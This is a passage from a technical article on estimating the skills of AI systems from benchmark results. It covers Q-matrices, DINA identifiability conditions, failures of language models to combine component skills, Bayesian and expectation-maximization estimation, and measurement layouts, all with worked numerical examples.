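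The first two mostly ranked the models in the same order, but one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. The two skill-based analyses disagreed more, because the Bayesian network rated social reasoning markedly higher than the diagnostic model did. The models had done badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only with a lower rating for social reasoning. The network also included a skill for world knowledge, which accounted for part of the failure.

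The estimates disagree at least partly because only the network included world knowledge as a skill. Adding world knowledge to the diagnostic model's Q-matrix might have removed much of the disagreement. Nobody knows the models' true social reasoning ability, so the experiment cannot show which estimate is better, and Jo and Wilson don't claim that it does. They recommend that evaluators repeat an analysis under other plausible theories and report where the conclusions change.

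They also put numbers on their objection to treating language models' errors as random. In their notation, the result on an item is

f(skills, Q) + s(x) + ε,

where ε is random error and s(x) is a shift caused by the way the question is put. Slip and guess rates cover only ε. Accuracy on a benchmark's original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on both the model and the task. On questions about causes, the original wording put a smaller Qwen model ahead of a larger one, and the rewordings reversed the order. The shifts were generally smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, at up to about eight points on film recommendations.

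Adding more items with the same wording does not remove such a shift and makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Averaging over many wordings helps if their effects cancel out, but this has to be assumed because nobody can draw a random sample from all the natural ways to ask a question.

### Having the skills but failing to combine them

Under the conjunctive rule, a system with every required skill can fail only by a slip. Language models often break this assumption. To measure by how much, researchers usually compare accuracy on the composite task with the product of the accuracies on its parts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) did this with pairs of school mathematics questions in which the answer to the first is a number needed in the second. If S₁ and S₂ are a system's accuracies on the two kinds of question separately, the gap is

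Δ = S(composite) − S₁ × S₂.

A system that gets 80% of the first steps and 70% of the second steps right should get 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the composite questions right. If it gets only 30% right, Δ is 30 − 56 = −26 percentage points, which suggests that it has trouble combining the steps.

The multiplication is valid only if errors on the two steps are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that, for longer chains, an error at one step must not make an error at the next more or less likely, given what came before. Without independence, a system with these accuracies could get both steps right anywhere between 50% of the time (if it never fails both steps of the same question) and 70% (if its failures overlap as much as possible). Dependence alone could therefore explain an observed 52%, but not an observed 30%. Even a result of 56% could hide a problem, if the errors overlap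 so much that the system should have reached 70%. For long chains, the range becomes too wide to be useful. Ten steps at 90% each give a product of 35%, but any result from 0 to 90% is possible.

These limits assume that the system performs each step as accurately within the composite task as it does in isolation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. In a composite task, a skill must work on the previous step's output, and isolated tests may include few inputs of that kind. A system could therefore pass every isolated test and still fail the composite task.

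Several experiments have found such failures in models that almost certainly had the component skills. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of Hamlet's country. The models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 separate steps correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), four models of seven or eight billion parameters answered 360 questions built from facts that the researchers had selected as reliably known. Three of the models failed between 10.8% and 16.7% of the questions, while Qwen3-8B failed none, so an evaluator cannot subtract a standard penalty for combination.

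The effect of combining skills also depends on which skills are combined. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested 61 models on questions that mix common sense with arithmetic. The gap between their accuracy on the separate steps and on the full question was much larger than in benchmarks that need only one type of reasoning. For models that process speech and other sounds, *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) found that the weak point varied by model and task, from picking out the right segment of a recording to formatting the answer.

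Wrong answers can help distinguish a missing skill from a failure to combine skills, but pass-or-fail records omit those answers. Asked about Hamlet's country, the small models often answered "Denmark", which shows that they had completed the first step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 open models. One of its nine composite tasks was to replace two words with their opposites and swap them, so that "rich humble" becomes "proud poor". The prompt contained worked examples of each operation and of the combination. Adding examples of the single operations usually made the models worse at the composite task, because they became more likely to perform only one of the two operations. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that the models couldn't do the other operation.

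### Supplying some of the steps

Instead of testing skills in isolation, evaluators can leave the task whole and give the system part of the solution. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) took questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one on dates and times, and had a large language model break them into steps and solve them. When one of six smaller models failed a question, they asked it again with the first step done, then with the first two done, and so on up to the last step. The least help that led to a correct answer marked where the model had been stuck.

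The method can distinguish models with nearly equal total scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both scored about 32% on dates and times. One common type of question involves finding overlaps between schedules and counting the free slots. When given every step but the last, Qwen still failed 23% of these questions, while Granite failed 8%.

The evidence that these failures come from combining skills is weaker. An and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 22% of questions when they supplied the overlaps, and on 44% when they also supplied the slot counts. They attribute this to interaction between skills that the model may have separately. But in isolation the model got only 18% of the overlap steps and 29% of the slot-counting steps right, so it may lack both skills.

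Some of An and colleagues' figures conflict with their claim that isolated tests overestimate what models can do in combination. Qwen2.5-7B's isolated accuracy was 70% on converting units of time, 71% on arithmetic with durations and 70% on producing the required output format. One type of question needs the first two skills twice and the third once, which gives a product of about 17%. The model solved 67% of these questions without help, and the other five models also scored above their products. The steps may be strongly dependent, or the isolated questions may be harder than the same steps in context. The second explanation would also explain why, in school mathematics, the models got 11% to 29% of the isolated number-extraction steps right but 78% to 94% of the full problems. An isolated test is a useful baseline only if it measures the skill as the composite task uses it.

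### Skills that work separately and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) avoids this difficulty by creating the skills from scratch. Each skill is a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 learned vectors that the researchers place before the input while leaving the language model unchanged. One skill shifts the digits of a number to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328. A second set of skills edits names or totals in records. The researchers trained each skill separately, then combined two skills either by placing both blocks before the same input (one call) or by running the model twice and giving the first output to the second skill (two calls).

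Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6% when the models did both operations in one call, and between 88.2% and 100% when they used two. For each of the four models that handled digits, one-call accuracy on all 27 ordered pairs of skills was significantly lower than the product of the two skills' separate accuracies. Since the models could carry out both operations in sequence, missing skills cannot explain most of the failures. The errors were also less informative than "Denmark" was, because most of the wrong digit strings matched neither operation performed alone.

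Further tests showed that success depended on the particular pairing:

- **Familiar partners.** The new digit skills combined well with operations that the model already knew and that had been present during their training, with a median accuracy of 100%.
- **Replacement.** After the researchers trained skills next to one another on two Qwen models, median accuracy in combination reached 98.0% and 95.3%. It fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when they replaced the partner with another block trained for the same operation, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone.
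- **Repair.** In one set of skills, retraining the second skill on failed combinations raised accuracy to 90.4% on the pairs used in training, but only to 10.4% when the first skill was new.

Soft prompts on small open models are an unusual kind of skill, and abilities that a model acquires in ordinary training may combine more easily. The contrast between one call and two still matters for evaluations, because a system that cannot combine two skills in a single answer may be able to do so if it can write down an intermediate result, as most agents can. An evaluator should therefore record whether the test allowed intermediate results.

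### Treating combination as a separate skill

Adding a column C, for "combining", to the Q-matrix and marking it for every composite task would allow for a system that has R, U and M but lacks C. The results in the running example could not identify such a system, however. All the items are composite, so under the conjunctive rule a system without C would do no better than guessing on any of them, and neither would a system with none of the other skills. The number of possible profiles would double from eight to 16, but they would still predict only five different patterns of results, and 12 of the 16 would share the same one.

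To separate C from the other skills, the evaluator needs items that test R, U and M without it. A system that passes those items but fails the composite tasks probably has trouble combining skills. But if such items existed, the evaluator would have had much less need to infer the skills from composite scores.

G-DINA's interaction term can't replace a separate column for the skill of combining. The term describes how much having both skills helps on an item across all systems, so it can't show that one system combines them worse than another. Without the column, trouble combining skills will tend to appear as a high slip rate if many systems share it, and will look like a missing skill if only one system has it.

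A single column may also be too simple. The replacement and repair tests suggest that combining is not one general ability, at least for soft prompts, and *AgentCoMa*'s results suggest that it depends on the types of reasoning involved. Giving each pair of skills its own column would require three extra columns in the example and 4,950 for a list of 100 skills. It would also make the diagnosis ambiguous again. System A passes RU items and fails UM and RM items, which earlier suggested that it lacks arithmetic. With a column for each pair, it might instead be good at arithmetic but unable to combine it with either of the other skills. Results on the three kinds of task fit both explanations, so an evaluator who takes combination failures seriously should report both.

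## Checking whether the tasks can reveal a skill never tested alone

If two skill profiles predict the same results on every kind of task, no amount of data on those tasks will distinguish them. An evaluator can find such profiles before testing any system, because they follow from the Q-matrix and the rule for combining skills. The problem usually involves skills that no task tests alone.

### What a pass and a failure show

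Under the conjunctive rule, a pass is more informative than a failure, because a system that reliably passes RU items must have both R and U, while one that reliably fails them may lack either or both. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2018) gives the example of a test in which one item needs only a first skill and another needs both the first and a second. Anyone without the first skill is expected to fail both items, so their results contain no information about the second skill.

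Ignoring slips and guesses, the three kinds of task in the running example give these results:

| Skills the system has | RU | UM | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, R only, U only or M only | fail | fail | fail |
| R and U | pass | fail | fail |
| U and M | fail | pass | fail |
| R and M | fail | fail | pass |
| R, U and M | pass | pass | pass |

The eight profiles fall into five groups. The evaluator can identify the exact profile of any system with at least two of the skills, although no task tests a skill alone. For example, a system that passes RU items has R and U, so if it fails UM items, it must lack M. The other four profiles all predict failure on every item, so the evaluator learns only that the system has at most one of the three skills, even with 20,000 items instead of 60.

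No skill profile predicts that a system will pass exactly two kinds of task, because any two kinds together need all three skills. If a system reliably passes RU and UM items but fails RM items, either the Q-matrix or the conjunctive rule is wrong for that system.

The same reasoning works for any Q-matrix in two steps. First, the system has every skill needed by the kinds of item it reliably passes. Second, it lacks a remaining skill if it fails an item that needs that skill and no others except those found in the first step. If there is no such item, the skill is undetermined, because the system would fail the same items with or without it. This procedure is practical even for 100 skills, although a computer could not check all 2¹⁰⁰ profiles.

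How often the problem arises depends on how capable the systems are. If each system has each of the three skills independently with probability 0.5, half of the systems fail every task. At a probability of 0.8, only about 10% do, and at 0.2, about 90% do. The same tasks can therefore show in detail which skills strong systems have, but show almost nothing about weak ones.

The disjunctive rule reverses the asymmetry. A system that fails RU items lacks both skills, but passing them shows only that it has at least one. Results on the three kinds of task identify every system with no skills or one skill, but cannot distinguish among the four profiles with two or three skills.

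### When everything in a DINA model is recoverable

In practice, the evaluator often has to estimate the slip and guess rates from the same results. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, established when this is possible under DINA. The quantities to recover are each item's slip and guess rates and the share of the population with each profile. They are *identifiable* if no other set of values predicts the same results. Assuming that every profile occurs in the population, and that having all of an item's skills raises the chance of passing it, this is the case exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

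1. Every skill has at least one item that needs only that skill. Under DINA, a Q-matrix with this property is called *complete*.
2. At least three items need each skill.
3. After the evaluator sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.

The running example fails the first condition, which is necessary in general. Suppose that no item needs U alone. Then every item that needs U also needs another skill, so a system with only U and a system with no skills both fail all of these items. The two systems also get the same results on items that don't need U, so the results can't distinguish them.

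The second condition is having enough data to estimate the error rates. Suppose two items test a single skill. The results supply three independent numbers: the pass rate on each item and the share of systems that pass both. But there are five unknowns, because we need the share of systems with the skill, plus a slip rate and a guess rate for each item. If half of the systems have the skill, with the usual slip rate of 10% and guess rate of 20%, then 55% pass each item and 42.5% pass both. The same results would occur if 60% had the skill, with a slip rate of about 16% and a guess rate of about 12%. Adding a third item gives as many independent numbers as unknowns, with seven of each.

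Gu and Xu's later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, describes an exception to this condition. When there are two skills with two single-skill items each, the model is identifiable as long as the skills are correlated, because the results on one skill help to calibrate the items for the other. In the paper's simulations, the estimates improved much more slowly with extra data when the skills were close to independent. The exception does not extend to a skill that only one item needs.

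Gu and Xu demonstrate the third condition with a ten-item test of two skills. One item needs only the first skill, one needs only the second, and the other eight need both. Those eight items show who has both skills, but to sort everyone else, the evaluator has only one item per skill and doesn't know either item's guess rate. That leaves four equations for five unknowns. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, Gu and Xu found two sets of estimates with exactly the same fit to the data. The guess rates for the two single-skill items were both about 20% in one set, but 32% and 5% in the other.

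The running example would satisfy all three conditions if it also had one item testing each of R, U and M alone. Gu and Xu simulated a six-item version of this design, with slip and guess rates of 20%. Increasing the number of test-takers from 400 to 2,000 reduced the mean squared errors of the estimates by about four-fifths. In general, K skills need at least K + log₂K + 1 items, with the logarithm rounded up, so three skills need six items and eight need 12. Including that many items is rarely difficult, but it is harder to meet the requirement that K of them each test a single skill.

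The second and third conditions matter less if the evaluator already knows the slip and guess rates, perhaps from earlier systems. According to the course handout *Partial Identifiability*, having every profile predict a different pattern of passes and failures is then sufficient under DINA. This is equivalent to the first condition. As Gu and Xu point out, diagnosing one system accurately still requires testing it on enough items.

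### What an evaluator can still classify

Many real tests are incomplete, and Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying worked out what evaluators can still learn from them. They call a skill *marginally identifiable* within a group of indistinguishable profiles if all the profiles include it or all lack it. The evaluator can then tell whether the system has that skill without knowing which profile is true.

They applied this to a set of 20 fraction-subtraction problems that involve eight skills. Only two of the skills are tested alone. The 256 possible profiles form 58 groups, of which 32 contain a single profile and the two largest contain 64 each. All but one of the problems require subtracting numerators, so the test shows little else about pupils who lack that skill. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying estimate that the test can determine for only 48% of pupils whether they know how to simplify before subtracting.

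Standard estimation methods still produce a full skill profile for everyone. In a simulation with 5,000 test-takers and three skills, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying fitted the same DINA model to the same data ten times from different random starting points. For someone who had failed every item, the estimated chance of having the third skill ranged from 4% to 89%. The data contained no information about whether such a person had that skill, so the estimate depended on the starting point.

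The paper's cautious method classifies a skill only if the result would be the same however the probability were divided among the indistinguishable profiles. Otherwise, it leaves the skill unclassified. For the third skill, the ordinary method misclassified between 19% and 44% of test-takers, depending on the run. The cautious method misclassified 4% and left 56% unclassified. That is a large share, but an evaluator who has to act on the results should know which classifications the test cannot support.

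An analyst can force a single answer by assuming that skills are independent in the population, so stable estimates don't prove that the problem has gone away. When Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying did this with the fraction data, the model implied that pupils who got every problem wrong could not subtract numerators but could probably do everything else.

### How the additive rule changes the answer

Now suppose a system with only some of the skills an item requires has an intermediate chance of passing it. In the running example, let the chance of passing an item be 0.1, plus 0.4 for each required skill the system has.

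| Skills the system has | RU | UM | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| R only | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| U only | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| M only | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| R and U | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| U and M | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| R and M | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| R, U and M | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All eight rows are different, so the tasks can reveal every profile without testing any skill alone. The evaluator can also calculate each skill directly. Adding the pass rates for RU and RM and subtracting the rate for UM cancels the effects of U and M:

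R = (P(RU) + P(RM) − P(UM) − 0.1) / 0.8.

This gives (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1 for a system with only R and 0 for a system with only U.

Köhn and Chiu, in *Assessing the Completeness of the Q-Matrix in Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling*, analyze the same three pairs of skills. They use "complete" more broadly, for any Q-matrix that separates all profiles under a given model. The three pairs are then incomplete under DINA but complete under a model with separate effects for each skill, with or without interactions. Calling a Q-matrix complete is therefore meaningless without naming the model.

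Even under these models, profiles can coincide by accident. Köhn and Chiu give an example with tasks RM, UM and RUM. A system with only M could match a system with R and U if M contributed as much as R on RM, as much as U on UM, and as much as R and U together on RUM. They consider such a coincidence rare.

For general models such as G-DINA, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* shows that single-skill items are unnecessary for almost all values of the model's parameters. One sufficient design has two separate sets of items plus some further items. Within each set, every skill can be paired with a different item that requires it, and the further items together require every skill. In the running example, three RU items, three UM items and two RM items would be enough. The conjunctive rule is one of the exceptions, because under it having only some of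 an item's required skills is no better than having none.

A case close to the conjunctive rule is nearly as bad. Suppose having one of the two skills raises the chance of passing only from 20% to 25%. An evaluator would then need roughly 750 RU and RM items in total to tell a system with only R from one with no skills, with a 5% chance of error either way. With the rates in the table above, the evaluator would need about 11. The tasks therefore reveal hidden skills only to the extent that having one of the two skills noticeably improves the results.

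An evaluator who assumes the additive rule when the conjunctive rule is correct can also wrongly report that a skill is absent. A system with only M would pass each kind of task about 20% of the time, by guessing. The closest row in the table is "None", at 10%, so the evaluator would conclude that the system lacks M. Under the conjunctive rule, the results don't show whether the system has M.

Testing skills in pairs doesn't always separate every profile under the additive rule. For example, four skills can be tested with four kinds of task arranged in a ring (AB, BC, CD and DA). A system with only A and C has exactly one of the two required skills for every task, and so does a system with only B and D. With the same numbers as before, both pass each kind of task 50% of the time. The other 14 profiles are all distinct, so there are 15 groups. Under the conjunctive rule there are only ten,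 because seven profiles would be expected to fail every task.

The same ambiguity arises whenever the skills fall into two classes and every task combines one from each. An evaluation might pair a subject, such as chemistry or law, with an operation, such as summarizing or calculating. If each skill contributes equally, a system that has all the subjects and none of the operations gets the same scores as one that has all the operations and none of the subjects. One task that needs two skills from the same class would distinguish the two systems.

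The ring fails Köhn and Chiu's condition for completeness, which evaluators can check in advance. The condition requires the Q-matrix to have as many linearly independent rows as there are skills, meaning that no row in that set is a weighted sum of the others. The ring has four skills but only three independent rows, because the rows for AB and CD add up to the same total as those for BC and DA. The condition is stricter than necessary if skills contribute unequally. If A added 50 percentage points and B added 30, the AB tasks alone would have pass rates of 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%, one for each combination of A and B. But evaluators rarely know such weights in advance, so it is still sensible to design tasks that meet the condition.

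### Designing tasks for a hidden skill

*Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) recommends a complete Q-matrix "unless additional information is available". The extra information can come from knowledge of the system, an assumption about how skills depend on each other, a record of intermediate steps, or a new test. The effects on the running example under the conjunctive rule are:

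| Design | Possible profiles | Groups | Profiles still indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU, UM and RM tasks only | 8 | 5 | None, R, U, M |
| The system is known to have R | 4 | 4 | No two profiles |
| U requires R, and M requires U | 4 | 3 | None, R |
| Each step scored, no guessing | 8 | 7 | None, M |
| Isolated test of M added | 8 | 6 | None, R, U |
| Isolated tests of R, U and M added | 8 | 8 | No two profiles |

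**The hidden skill can be paired with known skills.** If every system under test is known to be able to read tables, then an RM item is in effect a test of arithmetic. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying recommend combining a skill that cannot be tested alone with basic skills that most test-takers have. The evaluator then needs separate evidence that the systems have the basic skill in the form the task uses. If a system can add but cannot read the tables, its failures on RM items will look like a lack of arithmetic. Keeping the UM items gives a partial check, because a system that passes them has M whatever its other results suggest. But a system with only M would fail those items too, and the evaluator would not notice the mistake.

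**Assuming that some skills are prerequisites for others** reduces the number of possible profiles. If converting units requires reading tables, and arithmetic requires converting units, four profiles remain: none, R, RU and RUM. Systems with either of the first two are predicted to fail every task, which leaves three groups. A chain of ten skills has 11 possible profiles instead of 1,024. Gu and Xu expect that weaker conditions than theirs will suffice under such an assumption.

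The assumption may be false, however. System B from the first section violates it by having U and M but not R. The evaluator would detect this error because System B would pass only the UM items, a result that no remaining profile predicts. But a system with only U would fail every item, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it cannot convert units. Schoolchildren may acquire skills in a certain order because teachers introduce them in that order, which may not hold for a language model.

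**Scoring the intermediate steps.** Suppose the evaluator records whether a system found the right length before converting it (R, then U), converted before adding (U, then M), and read the table before adding (R, then M). R and U each come first in some task, but M always comes second. If a system never gets past a step without the skill for it, a system with only M and a system with no skills both stop at the first step of every task, so their scores are identical. Lin and Xu (2023), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models*, prove the general result that, if lucky passes may be impossible, full recovery requires every skill to appear alone as the first step of some task.

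Lucky passes can help when they occur, and Lin and Xu give an example in which later steps reveal a skill that never appears alone as a first step. In the running example, a system with a 20% guess rate would get past the first step on about four of 20 UM items and four of 20 RM items. Of those eight attempts, it would complete about seven if it had M and one or two if it did not. Evaluators can get the same evidence more efficiently by supplying the first step, as in the STaD experiments described earlier. Either way, they need tasks with identifiable steps and a reliable way to judge each one, and the scoring will not work for a system that solves the task another way.

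**An isolated test of M** would show whether any system has M, regardless of its other skills. If a system has M, its failures on UM items could then be attributed to a lack of U, and its failures on RM items to a lack of R. Only the profiles "none", "R only" and "U only" would remain indistinguishable from one another. An evaluator interested only in M would need no further tests. This is the most reliable remedy, but the problems with isolated tests described earlier, such as effort and hazard, still apply.

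### Checks to run before collecting data

1. List each kind of item with its required skills, and mark the skills that have an item of their own. If two skills always appear together, either merge them or write an item that needs only one of them.
2. Calculate the pass rates that each profile predicts, under both the conjunctive and the additive rule, and group the profiles that match. With 20 skills there are about a million profiles, which a computer can still go through. For longer lists, apply the two-step procedure to the profiles that seem most likely. For other rules, Köhn and Chiu (2016), in *A Procedure for Assessing the Completeness of the Q-Matrices*, give a method that covers any model expressible as a general cognitive diagnostic model.
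3. If the right rule is unknown, use pilot data or results from earlier systems to find the simplest one that fits. De la Torre has proposed a simulation-based check for completeness that starts this way. It performed well under most conditions, but it needs caution when samples are small and items are poor.
4. Find the two groups with the most similar predictions and simulate results for both, using the planned number of items. If the simulated results often overlap, add items of the kinds on which the groups differ.
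5. Estimate which group the system under test is likely to fall into. A design that works for strong systems may leave every skill of a weak one undetermined.
6. For every assumption about known skills or prerequisites, write down a result that would contradict it, and include the items that could produce that result.
7. Make sure that the evaluation will record item-level results and, where possible, intermediate steps.
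8. Decide in advance to report a skill as "undetermined" if the system's results are compatible with both having it and lacking it.

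## Estimating one system's skills from its results

The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each skill profile from the results. They give every profile a prior probability and multiply it by the chance that a system with that profile would produce the observed results. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### The calculation for one system

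Suppose a system attempts one item of each kind, passing the RU item and failing the UM and RM items. The conjunctive rule applies, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, and all eight profiles are equally likely at the start.

| Profile | Pass RU | Fail UM | Fail RM | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, R only, U only, M only (each) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.113 |
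| R and U | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.510 |
| U and M | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| R and M | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| R, U and M | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

The eight products sum to 1.129, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of a single skill is the sum of the probabilities of the profiles that include it. For R, this is (0.128 + 0.576 + 0.016 + 0.009)/1.129 = 0.65. U has the same probability, and M has 0.15. The evidence for R and U is still weak because one lucky guess would explain the only pass.

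More items with the same pattern soon settle the matter. Each further set of three makes "R and U" another 4.5 times as likely relative to each of the first four profiles. A system that fails everything is different:

| Items of each kind | Passes only RU: R and U (each) | Passes only RU: M | Fails everything: each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
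| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The last column stays at 0.25 because the first four profiles predict the same results, and each skill appears in one of the four. That value reflects only the prior. If the evaluator had initially believed that 90% of systems have M and 20% have each of the others, the same failures would have given M a probability of 0.86.

These probabilities only compare the listed profiles with one another, so the evaluator should also check whether the most probable profile could plausibly have produced the results. For example, System C from the first section passed 26 of 60 items, spread evenly over the three kinds. The calculation gives a probability above 99.99% that it has at most one skill, because every other profile fits the results even worse. Yet a system with at most one skill would pass 26 or more items only about once in 30,000 evaluations.

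### Estimating the error rates from many systems

The answer also depends on the slip and guess rates. With a guess rate of 40% instead of 20%, the single pass on RU would have raised the probability of R to only 0.52. An evaluator who doesn't know the rates usually estimates them with *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between calculating the probability that each system has each skill and re-estimating the rates.

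Suppose 2,000 systems attempt three items that need only arithmetic and have the same slip rate and the same guess rate. Of these systems, 737 pass all three items, 339 pass two, 411 pass one and 513 pass none.

1. Choose starting values, such as a slip rate of 30%, a guess rate of 30%, and half of the systems having the skill.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each system has the skill. It is 0.93 for three passes, 0.70 for two, 0.30 for one and 0.07 for none.
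3. Add up these probabilities. The total is about 1,081 systems with the skill, or 54%.
4. Re-estimate the error rates, counting each system in proportion to its probability. The 1,081 systems with the skill failed 596 of 3,244 attempts, so the new slip rate is 18%. The other 919 passed 652 of 2,756, so the new guess rate is 24%.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they no longer change.

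| Round | Slip rate | Guess rate | Share with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 54% |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 54% |
| 4 | 12% | 18% | 52% |
| Final | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The full DINA model works the same way. Step 2 calculates a probability for every profile, step 3 gives the share of systems with each profile, and step 4 estimates each item's slip rate from the systems that probably have all its skills. No round makes the observed results less likely, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one. If the example started with slip and guess rates of 70%, it would end with a slip rate of 80% and a guess rate of 90%, and it would label systems that have the skill as lacking it and vice versa. Analysts therefore run the procedure from several starting points and require that having an item's skills raise the chance of passing it.

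Step 2 is hard to run with long skill lists because it must go through every profile for every system in each round. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using random draws.

### Replacing the formula with a neural network

Neural cognitive diagnosis keeps the Q-matrix but learns from the data how skills combine. In the usual design, each system has a level h between 0 and 1 on every skill, and each item has a difficulty d between 0 and 1 on every skill it needs. For each skill the Q-matrix marks as needed, the model calculates a(h − d), where a is the item's discrimination. A small neural network converts these numbers into a predicted chance of passing. The network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher skill level never lowers that chance.

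Suppose a system has a level of 0.9 in reading tables and 0.3 in arithmetic, and an RM item has a difficulty of 0.6 on both. The gaps between level and difficulty are +0.3 and −0.3. Under a compensatory rule with equal weights, the gaps would cancel out, while under a strict conjunctive rule, the system would lack the arithmetic skill the item requires. The network learns whichever behavior best fits the results of systems with similar gaps.

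Training starts with random levels, difficulties and weights. The algorithm compares the predicted chances with the actual passes and failures, changes every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. To add a new system later, an evaluator can keep the network and the item difficulties fixed and fit only the new system's levels. The studies by Zhang, Gong and colleagues and by Arda and colleagues both use this kind of design.

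This flexibility requires the network to learn many more parameters than DINA, so it needs results from many systems. Like the standard methods that Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying tested, it can give a definite answer that depends only on its random starting values. Readers can see that a probability of 0.25 from the Bayesian calculation is uncertain, but they can't see this from a skill level of 0.31 from the network.

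### How AI data differ from exam data

If an evaluator has tested 12 systems and five of them have the skills for an item, that item's estimated slip rate can change only in steps of about 20 percentage points. Assuming that all 20 RU items share one slip rate would provide 100 attempts to estimate it from, instead of five. A later section covers how reliable the estimates are with few systems.

**Related systems.** Versions of one model often share training data and mistakes. If nine of the 12 systems belong to one family, the procedure will count a mistake they share as nine independent failures. The estimated proportion of systems with a skill also depends on which models someone chose to test, so it is a poor prior for a new model from a different developer.

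An evaluator can give a system the same item ten times, which rarely makes sense with a pupil, to see whether a failure was an accident or happens every time. But the ten results are not independent evidence about the system's skills. Suppose a system has R and U but always misreads the wording of one RU item. The odds that it has both skills rather than neither fall by a factor of eight after one failure on that item. If ten failures were treated as independent, the odds would fall by a factor of about a billion. It is safer to calculate one pass rate per item and base the certainty of the estimate on the number of different items.

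A single system can answer thousands of questions, far more than any pupil. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, argue that this allows an evaluator to profile a model from its own results alone. They also see the yearly change in the population of models as a reason to avoid depending on other models. They cite two factor analyses of language models' benchmark scores, carried out a few months apart. One found three factors and the other found a single general factor, probably because the samples of models differed.

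An evaluator who has results from only one system must get the items' difficulty from another source. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) argues that language models have made this practical because they can cheaply rate thousands of items against a written scale. The paper models the chance of passing an item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, a is the item's discrimination, and b is its difficulty, defined as the ability that gives a 50% chance of passing. Once the evaluator knows a and b for each item, they choose the value of θ that makes the system's passes and failures most likely.

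### Measurement layouts

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates several graded skills from one system's results. Its method, called a *measurement layout*, is a diagram of which task features and which properties of the system affect performance, with a formula for each connection. The properties include abilities, biases (such as a preference for turning left) and a level of unexplained noise. The evaluator enters the results, and a sampling program finds the combinations of these properties that would plausibly have produced them.

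They first applied it to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents must find a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The layout for 69 simple tasks includes two abilities, navigation and vision. The navigation part compares the agent's navigation ability with the distance to the reward, adjusting for whether the reward is behind the agent and for any left-right bias. The vision part compares the agent's visual ability with how small the reward is. Each part gives a number between 0 and 1. The layout multiplies these numbers, following the product rule for graded skills from the earlier section, because navigating well doesn't help an agent that cannot see the reward.

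No task tested navigation or vision alone, but the tasks varied in distance and size, so the program could estimate both. It estimated that Juohmaru, an agent that passed 54% of tasks, had a navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3 and a visual ability of 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9. The uncertainty was large, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.44. When Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results better than the average score did for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks. Agents that nearly always passed or nearly always failed had little variation in their results to explain.

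Since nobody knew these agents' true abilities, the researchers also ran a recovery study and split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with specified abilities and simulated their results on tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Passing such a test can also require memory, vision, and getting past ramps, platforms and lava. The other team knew the tests but not the agents, and had to work out the profiles. Its written descriptions were correct for around 75% of the agents. The typical errors (root mean squared), with every ability rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were:

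| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built only from features in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

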